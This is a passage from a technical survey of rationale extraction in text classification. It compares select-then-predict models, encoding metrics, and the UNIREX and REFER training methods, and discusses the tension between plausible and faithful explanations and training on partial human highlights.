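2. Find a mask h such that pred(h ⊙ x) = ŷ

*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes the second step as adding to the selection until its prediction matches the one from the full text. The full-text predictor has already produced the label, so the selector cannot affect it, and accuracy is that of the full-text predictor. This guarantee is narrower than the one in the three-step argument. The selected words are enough to produce the label, but the model may have used others as well.

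That promise would not expose the problem with "Iran". If "disappointed" alone produces a negative label, the selection passes the check, but the reader never learns about the country's role. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that this design rules out a dominant selector, but a selection can still omit the main reason for the decision.

They try to make the selections more informative by comparing labels. A user picks another label and marks the words that seem to support it. If the predictor also assigns that label based on those words, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it correctly labelled the story as business. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the mistake. For the film review, a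 user might mark "Interesting movie" as grounds for a positive label, and the search could then return "Iran".

Zheng and colleagues object that this runs the predictor on partly masked text, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce that risk by including randomly masked texts in training. Zheng and colleagues also want selection to come before prediction, and they think the selector should be understandable to people and should gather all the relevant evidence without bias. Jacovi and Goldberg reply in effect that a selector can be trusted as a neutral summariser only if it has no access to the task, and that no existing model met that condition. A selector trained on highlights that people made to justify known labels doesn't meet it either.

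### Measuring what the selection hides

Later work turns these worries into quantities. Puli and colleagues say that a selection is encoding if the fact that the selector chose those words gives information about the label beyond the words themselves. Let v be a set of positions in the text and a the words found there. Eᵥ is 1 if the selector picks exactly v and 0 otherwise. They measure encoding as

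φ = E[ I(Eᵥ ; y | xᵥ = a) ]

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing Eᵥ reduces uncertainty about the label y once the words are known, and E is the average over selections. In the invented example, the chance of a negative label is 60 per cent given the word "disappointed", 90 per cent if the selector also picked it, and 30 per cent if it did not. Ignoring the word's position, the uncertainty falls from 0.673 to an average of 0.468, so φ is 0.205 for this selection. It would be zero if picking the word told us nothing new.

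Their score, STRIPE-X, combines this with EVAL-X, the independent evaluator of Jethani and colleagues:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

EVAL-X is the average log-probability of the true label given the selected words alone. Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X can rank an encoding selection above a non-encoding one when selections must be short, and that STRIPE-X cannot if α is large enough. They set α to 20, which would subtract 4.1 in the example. Both parts of STRIPE-X rely on trained models, so poor estimates can still produce a wrong ranking.

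Hsia and colleagues show why EVAL-X is not a sufficient check on plausible selections. On film reviews, they chose words by how strongly each was associated with a classifier's label, using nothing else from the classifier. Because these words did express the sentiment, the evaluator's accuracy on selections of 10 to 100 tokens stayed within 10 per cent of its accuracy on the full text, and EVAL-X did not flag them.

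*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) measures unfaithfulness as the accuracy of a model's own predictor minus that of an independent predictor given the same selections. The independent predictor is a BERT model trained on full texts. Holvoet applied this measure to the information-bottleneck selector on FEVER, training on labels only. A claim cannot be checked without reading it, and a classifier given only the documents reached a validation accuracy of 0.53, so in one version Holvoet penalised the selector for picking any words from the claim. The table shows the most accurate run of each version at a selection rate of 10 per cent, and the last column gives the average gap over all runs.

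| Training | Share of claim selected | Own predictor | Independent predictor | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels only | 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| penalty for selecting the claim | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| extra loss to reduce the gap | 80% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The model was still right 82 per cent of the time when no words were selected from the claim, so the selector must have used the claim and passed on what it found. It may have passed on information about the claim's wording rather than just a label, because some of these selections repeat words from the document that also occur in the claim, and the predictor could have learned to reconstruct the claim from them. Even without the penalty, some runs selected only 2 to 4 per cent of the claim and had a test accuracy of 0.75 to 0.77, which explains why the average gap is so much larger than the best run's.

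The extra loss penalises differences between the two predictors' outputs on the same selection. It reduced the average gap from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised overlap with human highlights, although the selector never trained on any. Part of the gap probably arises because the independent predictor is unfamiliar with fragments.

A small gap is weak reassurance when the selector imitates people. An independent predictor could easily classify "disappointed" as negative, so the film review might show no gap even though "Iran" had determined the label. Holvoet's measure is good at detecting codes that only one predictor can interpret, but highlight supervision tends to replace such codes with commonly understood words.

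*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) uses two selectors. Merlin tries to help the classifier, Arthur, while Morgana tries to mislead it. Arthur may answer "don't know". *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) explains that, with two labels, if Arthur and Morgana play as well as possible and still almost never defeat Merlin, then Merlin's selections determine the label for almost all the data.

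Morgana could take a positive review containing "not disappointed" and show Arthur only "disappointed". To avoid being fooled, Arthur would have to stop treating that word as proof of a negative review, and Merlin would then have to find better evidence. The guarantee is weaker for datasets with certain asymmetric correlations between features. The 2022 paper gives reasons to think that training will rarely exploit these correlations, but one of those reasons is a conjecture.

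### When a checkable passage is enough

The remaining reply is that many users only need evidence they can check. A sentence that gives 1997 as an album's release date supports the claim that the album came out that year, even if the selector chose the sentence for an absurd reason.

The reply works when one passage can settle the question. It is less convincing for the book holder, because a reader who sees only "nice" cannot know that the clamps fall off. A selector that first infers a label and then imitates how people justify it will tend to leave out evidence against it, as the original annotators were free to do. The reader can confirm that the passage supports the label but must read the full text to find out whether anything contradicts it.

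The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to challenge the decision itself. A person refused a loan may accept that the selected income figure is accurate and still want to know whether the model would have selected it for an applicant from a different neighbourhood, which requires testing the selector.

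## Measured trade-offs between plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

Training on highlights pulls a selector towards words that people accept as evidence, and these may not be the words that the classifier depends on. Papers often describe this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, which can mean three different things:

- An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. One example with opposite scores is enough to show this.
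- Training a model for one quality lowers the other. Showing this takes versions of one model that differ only in their training loss, and enough repeated runs to rule out chance.
- No model can have both. Showing this takes a proof, and a single model with both would refute it.

The word "horror" in the film reviews shows that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) cites earlier work in which the two did not correlate. Kamp and colleagues found that how well a model learned to find highlighted words was unrelated to how sufficient those words were. Neither result shows a trade-off, which would require the two scores to move in opposite directions as the training changes.

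An explanation can in principle be both plausible and faithful. If a classifier ignored "horror" and relied on "lacks cohesion", then "lacks cohesion" would be both. But that classifier might get more reviews wrong, since "horror" does predict the label. A model may therefore achieve both qualities by ignoring useful clues, so any measurement has to include accuracy.

### What a Pareto frontier shows

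A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of such models. Here are four invented ones:

| Model | Token F1 with highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Models A, B and D are on the frontier. C is not, because B beats it on both scores. Going from A to B raises agreement by 0.20 and lowers comprehensiveness by only 0.05, while going from B to D raises agreement by 0.15 and lowers comprehensiveness by the same amount. Researchers often look for models on the frontier by minimising a weighted sum of two losses and repeating the training with different weights.

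With two scores, a frontier with more than one point always slopes downwards, because a model that was worse on both scores would not be on it. Random variation between training runs would produce a frontier even if the two qualities were unrelated. The frontier also covers only the models trained so far. A new method that scored 0.80 and 0.55 would beat all four models, which would show that the old frontier was a limit of the old methods.

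### UNIREX

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility together. Their classifier reads the full text, and a separate component, the extractor, scores every word and marks the top k per cent as the explanation. This is not a select-then-predict model, but the extractor learns from human highlights just as a supervised selector does. The loss has four parts:

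L = L(label) + α₁·L(comp) + α₂·L(suff) + α₃·L(highlights)

The last part is the cross-entropy between the extractor's scores and the highlights. For the middle two, let CE(text) be −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label on some version of the text, and let m be a fixed margin, which can differ between the two losses:

- L(comp) = max(−m, CE(full text) − CE(text without the selection)) + m
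- L(suff) = max(−m, CE(selection alone) − CE(full text)) + m

In the invented film review, the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.55 on the remainder. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.60, so with a margin of 1 the comprehensiveness loss is 0.51. The loss reaches zero when the probability on the remainder falls to 0.33. Without the margin, the classifier could keep lowering its loss by assigning ever higher probability to the wrong label whenever the selection is missing.

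Selecting the top k per cent is a binary step with no usable gradient, so the two faithfulness losses train the classifier and the highlights train the extractor. Chan and colleagues tried both separate and shared encoders. With separate encoders, the extractor learns to reproduce the annotators' highlights and gets no information from the classifier, while the classifier learns to depend on whatever the extractor selects. With a shared encoder, the extractor and classifier differ only in their output layers, and every loss updates the encoder.

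Each cell in the table gives three results, in this order: separate encoders without the faithfulness losses, separate encoders with all the losses, and a shared encoder with all the losses. Lower sufficiency is better. The task score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E, and macro F1 for the rest.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 / 0.319 / 0.302 | 0.255 / 0.167 / 0.113 | 0.844 / 0.858 / 0.826 | 0.949 / 0.938 / 0.937 |
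| Movie Reviews | 0.024 / 0.283 / 0.313 | 0.238 / 0.216 / 0.213 | 0.943 / 0.937 / 0.917 | 0.958 / 0.943 / 0.948 |
| CoS-E | 0.180 / 0.293 / 0.390 | 0.390 / 0.321 / 0.424 | 0.761 / 0.764 / 0.751 | 0.641 / 0.625 / 0.621 |
| MultiRC | 0.127 / 0.135 / 0.198 | 0.322 / 0.165 / 0.171 | 0.718 / 0.719 / 0.717 | 0.699 / 0.675 / 0.692 |
| e-SNLI | 0.311 / 0.335 / 0.353 | 0.371 / 0.346 / 0.356 | 0.879 / 0.870 / 0.876 | 0.908 / 0.905 / 0.906 |

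On the film reviews, the extractor trained without the faithfulness losses picked rationales that were plausible but not very faithful. It reached an AUPRC of 0.943 against the human highlights, but deleting the words it picked lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.024 on average.

With separate encoders, adding the faithfulness losses improved both faithfulness scores on all five datasets and changed AUPRC, the plausibility measure, by at most 1.5 points. The task score fell on every dataset, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The added losses never change the extractor, so this design could hardly have lowered plausibility, and any drop in performance had to come from the classifier.

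Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict when the encoder is shared. On every dataset, the shared design's AUPRC was 0.1 to 2.6 points lower than that of the extractor trained on highlights alone. Sharing the encoder may itself explain part of this gap, because Chan and colleagues give no results for a shared encoder without the faithfulness losses that would rule this out. On SST, enlarging the extractor's output layer in the shared design raised AUPRC from 0.826 to 0.845 but worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154, which also suggests a small trade-off.

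The two faithfulness scores conflicted more with each other than with plausibility. On SST, the shared design scored 0.350 on comprehensiveness and 0.310 on sufficiency when trained with the comprehensiveness loss but not the sufficiency loss. When the sufficiency loss replaced the comprehensiveness loss, it scored 0.166 and 0.152. Plausibility, measured by AUPRC, was 0.83 or 0.84 in both cases.

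On SST, the UNIREX version with separate encoders and all the losses had the highest AUPRC and comprehensiveness of the 16 methods compared. By these scores, a single model can do well on both. However, all the UNIREX results are averages over only three training runs, and some vary widely. For example, the comprehensiveness of 0.283 on film reviews has a standard deviation of 0.217.

### One average for three aims

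To rank methods on all the scores at once, Chan and colleagues introduced Normalized Relative Gain (NRG). It rescales each score by the best and worst results in the comparison:

NRG(z) = (z − worst) / (best − worst)

Accuracy on SST ranged from 78.78 to 94.86 per cent, so an accuracy of 93.81 per cent is rescaled to (93.81 − 78.78)/(94.86 − 78.78) = 0.935. The composite NRG is the average of three scores, for faithfulness (the mean of comprehensiveness and sufficiency), plausibility (the mean of AUPRC and token F1) and task performance.

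By this measure, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9 per cent. Its closest competitor among methods trained on highlights was A2R+P, a select-then-predict model whose task F1 on MultiRC was only 0.414. The joint select-then-predict model in ERASER reached 0.655 on MultiRC when trained with highlights, so part of UNIREX's lead is probably due to a weak baseline.

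The average can also hide a large loss. One version of UNIREX uses no highlights and instead trains the classifier to depend on words picked by Integrated Gradients. On MultiRC, it compares with the shared-encoder version as follows:

| Training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Faithfulness NRG | Plausibility NRG | Task NRG | Composite NRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without highlights | 0.505 | −0.071 | 0.188 | 0.956 | 0.236 | 0.939 | 0.711 |
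| with highlights | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.717 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.784 |

The version with highlights has the better composite score, although its comprehensiveness is less than half that of the version without them. If faithfulness counted double, the version without highlights would score higher, 0.772 to 0.683.

Averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one faithfulness score can also mislead. On CoS-E, A2R+P answered 20.9 per cent of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among five options. Its output barely changed whatever text it received, so its comprehensiveness was 0.001 and its sufficiency a perfect 0.000. These average out to a faithfulness NRG of 0.500. The model was useless, but its plausibility NRG of 0.951 helped raise its composite to 0.488.

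A method's NRG also depends on which methods it is compared with. The same raw scores for FRESH on e-SNLI give a composite NRG of 0.518 in *UNIREX* and 0.457 in a later paper that compares FRESH with different methods.

### REFER

That later paper is *REFER* by Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023). It keeps UNIREX's four losses but lets the faithfulness losses train the extractor as well. To do so, it needs a substitute for the missing gradient of the top-k step. Let s be the extractor's word scores, r(s) the mask that marks the top k per cent, g the gradient of the loss with respect to that mask, and ε random noise. The substitute gradient for the scores is

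r(s + ε) − r(s − λg + ε)

The method compares the current selection with the one it would make after shifting the scores in the direction that lowers the loss. An adaptive procedure sets λ, which scales the shift, during training. The paper has a plus sign before λ, which would shift the scores in the wrong direction.

In the invented review, the earlier scores were 0.95 for "superb", 0.70 for "but", 0.60 for "acting" and 0.55 for "rescues", so the top three are "superb", "but" and "acting". If the gradient is 0.2 for "but", −0.3 for "rescues" and zero elsewhere, with λ = 1 and no noise, the shifted scores are 0.50 for "but" and 0.85 for "rescues", and "rescues" replaces "but" in the selection. The substitute gradient is 1 for "but", −1 for "rescues" and 0 for the other words, so a training step lowers the score of "but" and raises that of "rescues".

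Because the faithfulness losses can train the extractor without any highlights, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini could test a version that UNIREX's separate encoders do not allow. They trained REFER for plausibility only, for faithfulness only, and for both:

| Dataset | Trained for | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 | AUPRC | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | plausibility | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
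| | faithfulness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.444 | 0.596 | 0.907 |
| | both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.911 |
| CoS-E | plausibility | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.699 | 0.768 | 0.614 |
| | faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 0.669 | 0.632 |
| | both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.688 | 0.739 | 0.642 |

On e-SNLI, adding highlights to the training for faithfulness raised token F1 from 0.444 to 0.813. Comprehensiveness barely changed, sufficiency got slightly worse, and the task score rose a little. On CoS-E, the same change cut comprehensiveness by more than half and clearly worsened sufficiency. The tables don't include variation between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the two on CoS-E are large.

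The content of the highlights may explain the contrast. On e-SNLI, highlights alone are enough for a suitably trained classifier, but on CoS-E a classifier does better with the full question. If the highlights leave out information the classifier needs, the classifier cannot use that information while the selection stays both plausible and faithful. This explanation fits both datasets but has not been tested.

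Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also trained REFER on CoS-E with each combination of 0, 0.5 and 1 as weights for the faithfulness and plausibility losses. They report a "slight reverse correlation" between faithfulness and plausibility, with stable task performance. They give no coefficient, and nine settings on one dataset are weak evidence. They conclude that REFER cannot exceed a certain level of both on CoS-E, which is a limit of the method on that dataset, not of models in general.

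Here too, the composite score does not show the problem, because on CoS-E the version of REFER trained for both aims has the highest composite of the three versions, 0.808, despite having the lowest comprehensiveness. The abstract reports a gain of 3 per cent over earlier methods on this dataset, but in the paper's results table UNIREX with separate encoders scores 0.813. The improvement is clear on e-SNLI, where REFER scores 0.957 against 0.838 for the best version of UNIREX.

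### Accuracy and plausibility with a frozen encoder

Resck, Raimundo and Poco, in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, left the explanation method alone and changed only the classifier. They froze the language model and trained just the final classification layer. Its second loss compares the human highlight with random words from the same text:

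L(contrast) = −ln( exp(g(highlight)) / Σ exp(g(s)) )

Here g is the classifier's raw score for the true label when it receives only those words, and the sum covers the highlight and two random selections. If the highlight scores 2.0 and the random selections score 1.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.46. The loss falls as the gap between the highlight's score and the random selections' scores widens. Training minimises w·L(label) + (1 − w)·L(contrast), and an algorithm chose 30 values of w to cover the frontier. With only one layer to train, the problem is convex, so training can reliably find a best solution for every value of w.

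The table shows how the classifiers the researchers recommend on HateXplain differ from ones trained on labels alone. TF-IDF is a simple classifier based on weighted word counts. To measure plausibility, the researchers applied LIME to each classifier and compared its word scores with the human highlights. They excluded posts labelled offensive and reversed the sign of sufficiency so that an increase is an improvement.

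| Classifier | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.8 points | +1.1 points | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.8 points | +2.5 points | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| TF-IDF | −9.4 points | +7.0 points | +0.13 | −0.10 |

On film reviews and tweets, AUPRC rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points, usually improving. About half of DistilBERT's best-explained posts had a perfect AUPRC from the start, and the others gained 3.3 points on average. Resck and colleagues picked the recommended classifiers by eye from the test results, which makes the trade-off look somewhat better than a developer could expect on new data.

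They describe the effect on faithfulness as favourable because sufficiency mostly improved and comprehensiveness usually fell only slightly. But the contrastive loss trains the classifier on highlights without the surrounding text, so it may become more confident about short fragments simply because it has seen them in training. Comprehensiveness is less directly related to what they trained, and the results generally don't show that the classifiers came to depend more on the words LIME marked. There were exceptions, such as BERT-Large on HateXplain, where comprehensiveness rose by 0.03 with LIME and 0.06 with SHAP, another explanation method.

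Resck and colleagues also varied the weight of Mathew and colleagues' attention loss from 0.001 to 100 on all three HateXplain labels. The version they chose had an accuracy of 67.5 per cent, an AUPRC of 0.720 and a comprehensiveness of 0.53. Their own method had a slightly lower accuracy (66.5 per cent), a slightly higher AUPRC (0.730) and a lower comprehensiveness (0.40). The attention loss can change the whole network, which may be why the classifier trained with it depended more on the marked words.

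With one exception, no classifier was best on both accuracy and plausibility. This was taken as further evidence of a trade-off, but it is weak support because any comparison of 30 similar models would probably give the same result. The better evidence is that DistilBERT's accuracy on HateXplain fell steadily as the weight on highlights grew. On tweets, however, TF-IDF improved on both accuracy and plausibility.

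### Changing the model or only the explanation

A rise in agreement with human highlights can mean that the classifier now uses the highlighted words, or that only the explanation has changed.

When UNIREX uses separate encoders and no faithfulness losses, its classifier is trained on labels, its extractor is trained on highlights, and neither affects the other. Its AUPRC and token F1 match those of FRESH+P, a select-then-predict model trained on highlights, to the second decimal on all five datasets. The two models therefore seem to use the same extractor with very different classifiers. The words it selects may be good evidence for a reader, but they cannot show how UNIREX's classifier reached its label.

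Such an explanation may not even support the prediction. Chan and colleagues showed five people 50 SST excerpts with a model's selection marked and asked which label the model had predicted. They guessed correctly 41.2 per cent of the time for A2R+P, which had an AUPRC of 0.856 on SST, and 83.6 per cent of the time for UNIREX with separate encoders and all the losses. The A2R+P result was worse than chance. For example, A2R+P labelled the excerpt "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" positive but selected much the same words as the annotator. Human highlights support the correct label, so when the model is wrong, a selector that copies them well will tend to select evidence against the model's prediction.

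REFER has a milder version of this problem. On e-SNLI, token F1 was 0.80 when its prediction was right and 0.70 when it was wrong, while sufficiency worsened from 0.049 to 0.157. Users most need an explanation when the prediction is wrong, and in those cases the selected words still looked fairly sensible but accounted for less of the classifier's confidence.

Resck and colleagues use this distinction to answer Jacovi and Goldberg, who consider the pursuit of plausible explanations an ethical problem. Resck and colleagues argue that, since LIME is never trained on the highlights, the explanations improve only because the classifier's decisions have changed. Their design does rule out an explainer trained to produce explanations people like. But the classifier may still use words people would reject, and the slight drop in comprehensiveness gives some reason to suspect that it does.

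*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) presents a model that learns its own selector but trains its classifier on unaltered texts, so that the selections explain the classifier's decisions without determining them.

Plausibility can also rise without highlights. Metzner and colleagues found that highlights made their cancer classifiers' explanations more plausible only when combined with full pathology reports. Adding more labelled reports instead of highlights produced statistically similar plausibility.

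### When the score is also the training target

UNIREX and REFER train on losses that closely follow the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores they report. An experiment on SST by Chan and colleagues shows that such scores may then be weak evidence of faithfulness. They trained classifiers to depend on words chosen in four ways, including at random and by inverting the human highlights. The first row shows an ordinary classifier explained with Integrated Gradients, for comparison.

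| Words the classifier trained to depend on | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.938 |
| random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 0.941 |
| words people highlighted | 0.232 | 0.249 | 0.938 |
| words people did not highlight | 0.242 | 0.357 | 0.935 |
| words picked by Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.930 |

Training raised comprehensiveness in every case, and slightly more for the words people had rejected than for those they had marked. It rose even for randomly chosen words, which a classifier cannot predict in a new text, and this suggests that the classifier had learned to lose confidence whenever words were missing. Sufficiency was worse for both the random and the rejected words, so checking both scores would reveal a problem that comprehensiveness alone does not show.

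Scores on unfamiliar texts raise the same doubt. After training on SST, UNIREX with separate encoders had a comprehensiveness of 0.167 and a sufficiency of 0.115 on a hate speech dataset, where its classifier's F1 was only 10.4 per cent. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks, but the classifier may instead have learned a general reaction to deleted text. REFER had similar results on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to trip up models that rely on word overlap. Training with the extra losses improved sufficiency from 0.305 to 0.071 and comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320, but accuracy fell slightly, from 67.1 to 66.1 per cent.

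Chrysostomou and Aletras found that even ordinary classifiers can get misleadingly high sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on new kinds of text. They normalised both measures so that higher is better. For a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, randomly chosen words had a sufficiency of 0.23 on Yelp and 0.41 on SST, while comprehensiveness rose from 0.12 to 0.17. They recommend always scoring random selections too, and trusting an explanation method only to the extent that it outscores them.

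Research on language models that explain their own answers faces the same difficulty. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations chosen for higher faithfulness scores, because nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) criticises earlier methods for matching explanations to outside answer keys instead of checking consistency with the model's own reasoning.

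### A comparison that would separate the cases

Recent studies cover parts of the necessary experiment. In 2025, Eilertsen and colleagues varied the strength of their attention loss, but the tables reporting those results omit faithfulness. Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency but used one fixed weight for their attention loss. *Disagreeing Rationales* measured both plausibility and faithfulness while varying the form of the highlights.

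A full comparison would start with two classifiers that have the same encoder and training texts. One learns from labels only, and the other also learns from the highlight and faithfulness losses. The trained extractor's selections would then go to both classifiers, along with random selections of the same length. Comprehensiveness should come out roughly as follows:

| What training changed | Extractor's words, labels-only classifier | Extractor's words, trained classifier | Random words, trained classifier |
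|---|---|---|---|
| only the explanation | low | low | low |
| the classifier now uses the highlighted words | low | high | low |
| the classifier now reacts to any deletion | low | high | high |

UNIREX gives approximate values for two of these cells on SST. The extractor's words had a comprehensiveness of 0.142 with a classifier trained on labels and 0.319 with one trained on all the losses, which rules out a change in the explanation alone as the cause. The random-word score of 0.171 comes from a classifier trained on random words, so it does not fill the third cell, which is needed to decide between the other two possible causes.

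To find out whether training on highlights reduces faithfulness, researchers would train and evaluate a selector at several highlight weights, including zero, with several runs at each. They could use REFER because its extractor can train without highlights. They should report accuracy, agreement with the highlights, comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately, and split the last three by whether the prediction was correct.

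At least one test should also be left out of the training loss. One option is to replace words, such as "Iran" with "Hawaii" in a film review, because a classifier can't score well on this test by reacting to gaps in the text. In a strict select-then-predict model, where sufficiency is perfect by design, such replacements would also show whether a stronger highlight loss makes the selector leave more of the words it relies on out of the rationale.

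## Learning from a small number of highlighted examples

Most of the models trained on highlights so far had a highlight for every training text. Few organisations could collect that many. ERASER's medical annotators needed 31 minutes per article, so exhaustively highlighting the 7,958 training articles in Evidence Inference would take more than 4,000 hours. Labels are often easier to collect, and may already exist in an organisation's records. Many researchers have therefore studied a compromise in which every training text has a label but only some have highlights.

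The number of highlighted examples needed depends on how training uses the texts without highlights. Researchers have tried adding a highlight loss for the texts that have highlights, classifying each text before extracting the evidence, training on highlights predicted by a model, and using a signal from a model trained for another task.

### Adding a highlight loss where a highlight exists

Paranjape and colleagues gave their information-bottleneck selector highlights for a quarter of the training texts. For those texts, a highlight loss replaces the term that controls length:

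L = E[−ln q(y | m ⊙ x)] − γ·Σⱼ hⱼ·ln pⱼ

The first term is the label loss, as before. In the second, hⱼ is 1 if the annotator highlighted sentence j and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the selector's probability of picking that sentence, and γ is a weight. In this form, picking a sentence that the annotator did not highlight adds nothing to the loss. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as using the full cross-entropy, which does penalise extra sentences, and as keeping the unsupervised objective for the other texts. At test time the selector picks a fixed share of the sentences, so it cannot pick all of them.

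The task scores in the table are weighted F1, which weights each label's F1 by the label's frequency. The "highlights as input" column gives scores for a predictor trained and tested on human highlights alone.

| Dataset | Task: full text | Task: labels only | Task: 25% highlights | Task: highlights as input | Token F1: labels only | Token F1: 25% highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
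| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, the strict model scored within a point of the full-text model, and its agreement with human highlights rose by 21 and 29 points, respectively. On MultiRC, that agreement was higher than for a pipeline trained on all the highlights, which had a token F1 of 41.2. Adding more highlights gave progressively smaller gains.

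Results on the film reviews were much less encouraging. Highlights closed only a fifth of the gap in task F1, and token F1 stayed about level with a random selection of the same length. One reason is probably that the selector had to choose whole sentences making up 40 per cent of each review, while the annotator had marked short phrases. On Evidence Inference, much of the annotation could not help because the highlighted evidence was often missing from the shortened articles.

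Paranjape and colleagues count BoolQ as a success because the model's score of 63.4 is close to the full-text score. But the model scored 65.2 without highlights, so the highlights seem to have lowered accuracy there while improving agreement. The predictor that received human highlights beat the full-text model on every dataset, by 20 points on BoolQ. Better selection could raise accuracy a good deal, although some of that predictor's advantage may come from annotators knowing the label.

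If only 0.5 per cent of the training texts have highlights, a random batch of 32 texts will include a highlighted one about one time in seven, and the other training steps won't use highlights at all. Chan and colleagues repeat the highlighted texts often enough for every batch to contain some. On SST, UNIREX's extractor had an AUPRC of about 0.75 with highlights on 0.5 per cent of the training texts, compared with 0.83 to 0.86, depending on the design, with highlights on all of them. Random scores got 0.45.

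The reported results are similar on CoS-E, where 0.5 per cent of the training set is about 44 questions. Both datasets have short texts in which people marked a large share of the words, so a few dozen highlighted examples may help less in long documents where evidence is rare.

Learning from highlights requires a trainable extractor. When Chan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to pick the words, its AUPRC was lower with training on highlights than without, regardless of the number of highlights. They attribute this to the method having no parameters of its own that could learn what people mark.

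### Classifying first and extracting second

Pruthi and colleagues start from the joint probability of a label y and its evidence e, given a text x. They factorise it in two ways:

- Extract, then classify: p(e | x)·p(y | e)
- Classify, then extract: p(y | x)·p(e | y, x)

If the extractor comes first and learns from highlights, both factors need e, so the model can train only on the highlighted texts. If the classifier comes first, it needs only labels and can train on everything. The loss is then

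L = −Σ(all texts) ln p(y | x) − Σ(highlighted texts) ln p(e | y, x)

BERT predicts the label, and a conditional random field (CRF) uses BERT's word vectors to mark the evidence. A CRF scores a whole sequence of yes-or-no marks together, adding a score for each word and for each pair of neighbouring marks. Suppose marking "superb", "acting" and "rescues" scores 2.0, −0.5 and 1.5, leaving a word unmarked scores 0, and each switch between marked and unmarked subtracts 1. Marking only "superb" and "rescues" gives 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, while marking all three gives 3.0. The CRF therefore selects the unbroken phrase, even though "acting" looks like weak evidence on its own.

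The CRF can also use separate weights for each label. The word "brilliant" is then likely to count as evidence if the classifier labels the review positive, and unlikely to count if it labels the review negative.

For film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues combined 25,000 labelled reviews from IMDb with 1,200 reviews highlighted by Zaidan and colleagues. Their other task was detecting propaganda in single sentences from news articles, with highlights for 5 per cent of the 10,800 training sentences. The table gives token F1 in per cent.

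| Method | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| highest attention weights, no highlights | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| supervised attention | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| CRF trained on highlights only | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| classify, then extract | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| classify, then extract, using the predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| classify, then extract, using the true label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

On film reviews, a CRF trained only on the 1,200 highlights scored 15 points higher than unsupervised attention, and learning from the labels as well added just 2.8 points. Giving the extractor the predicted label added 0.9 points on film reviews but nothing on propaganda, where the classifier often got the label wrong. Giving it the true label raised the propaganda extraction score to 45.0.

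With fewer than about 100 highlighted reviews, supervised attention did best, because it adds no new parameters to train. Above that number, classifying and then extracting was better. The extra labels helped extraction less as the number of highlights grew.

Classifying first gives up the select-then-predict guarantee. The formula for extracting first assumes that the rest of the text has no bearing on the label once the evidence is known, and a strict model enforces this by giving the predictor only the evidence. A classifier that comes first reads the whole review and chooses the label before the extractor marks any words. It could rely on "horror" while the extractor marks "lacks cohesion", and the loss would not penalise the mismatch.

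Pruthi and colleagues show that their extractor can find evidence for either label. One reviewer reports that critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring" but disagrees with them. The extractor marks the critics' verdict when given the negative label and the reviewer's own praise when given the positive one. This is useful to someone weighing both sides, but it does not explain why the classifier predicted one label over the other.

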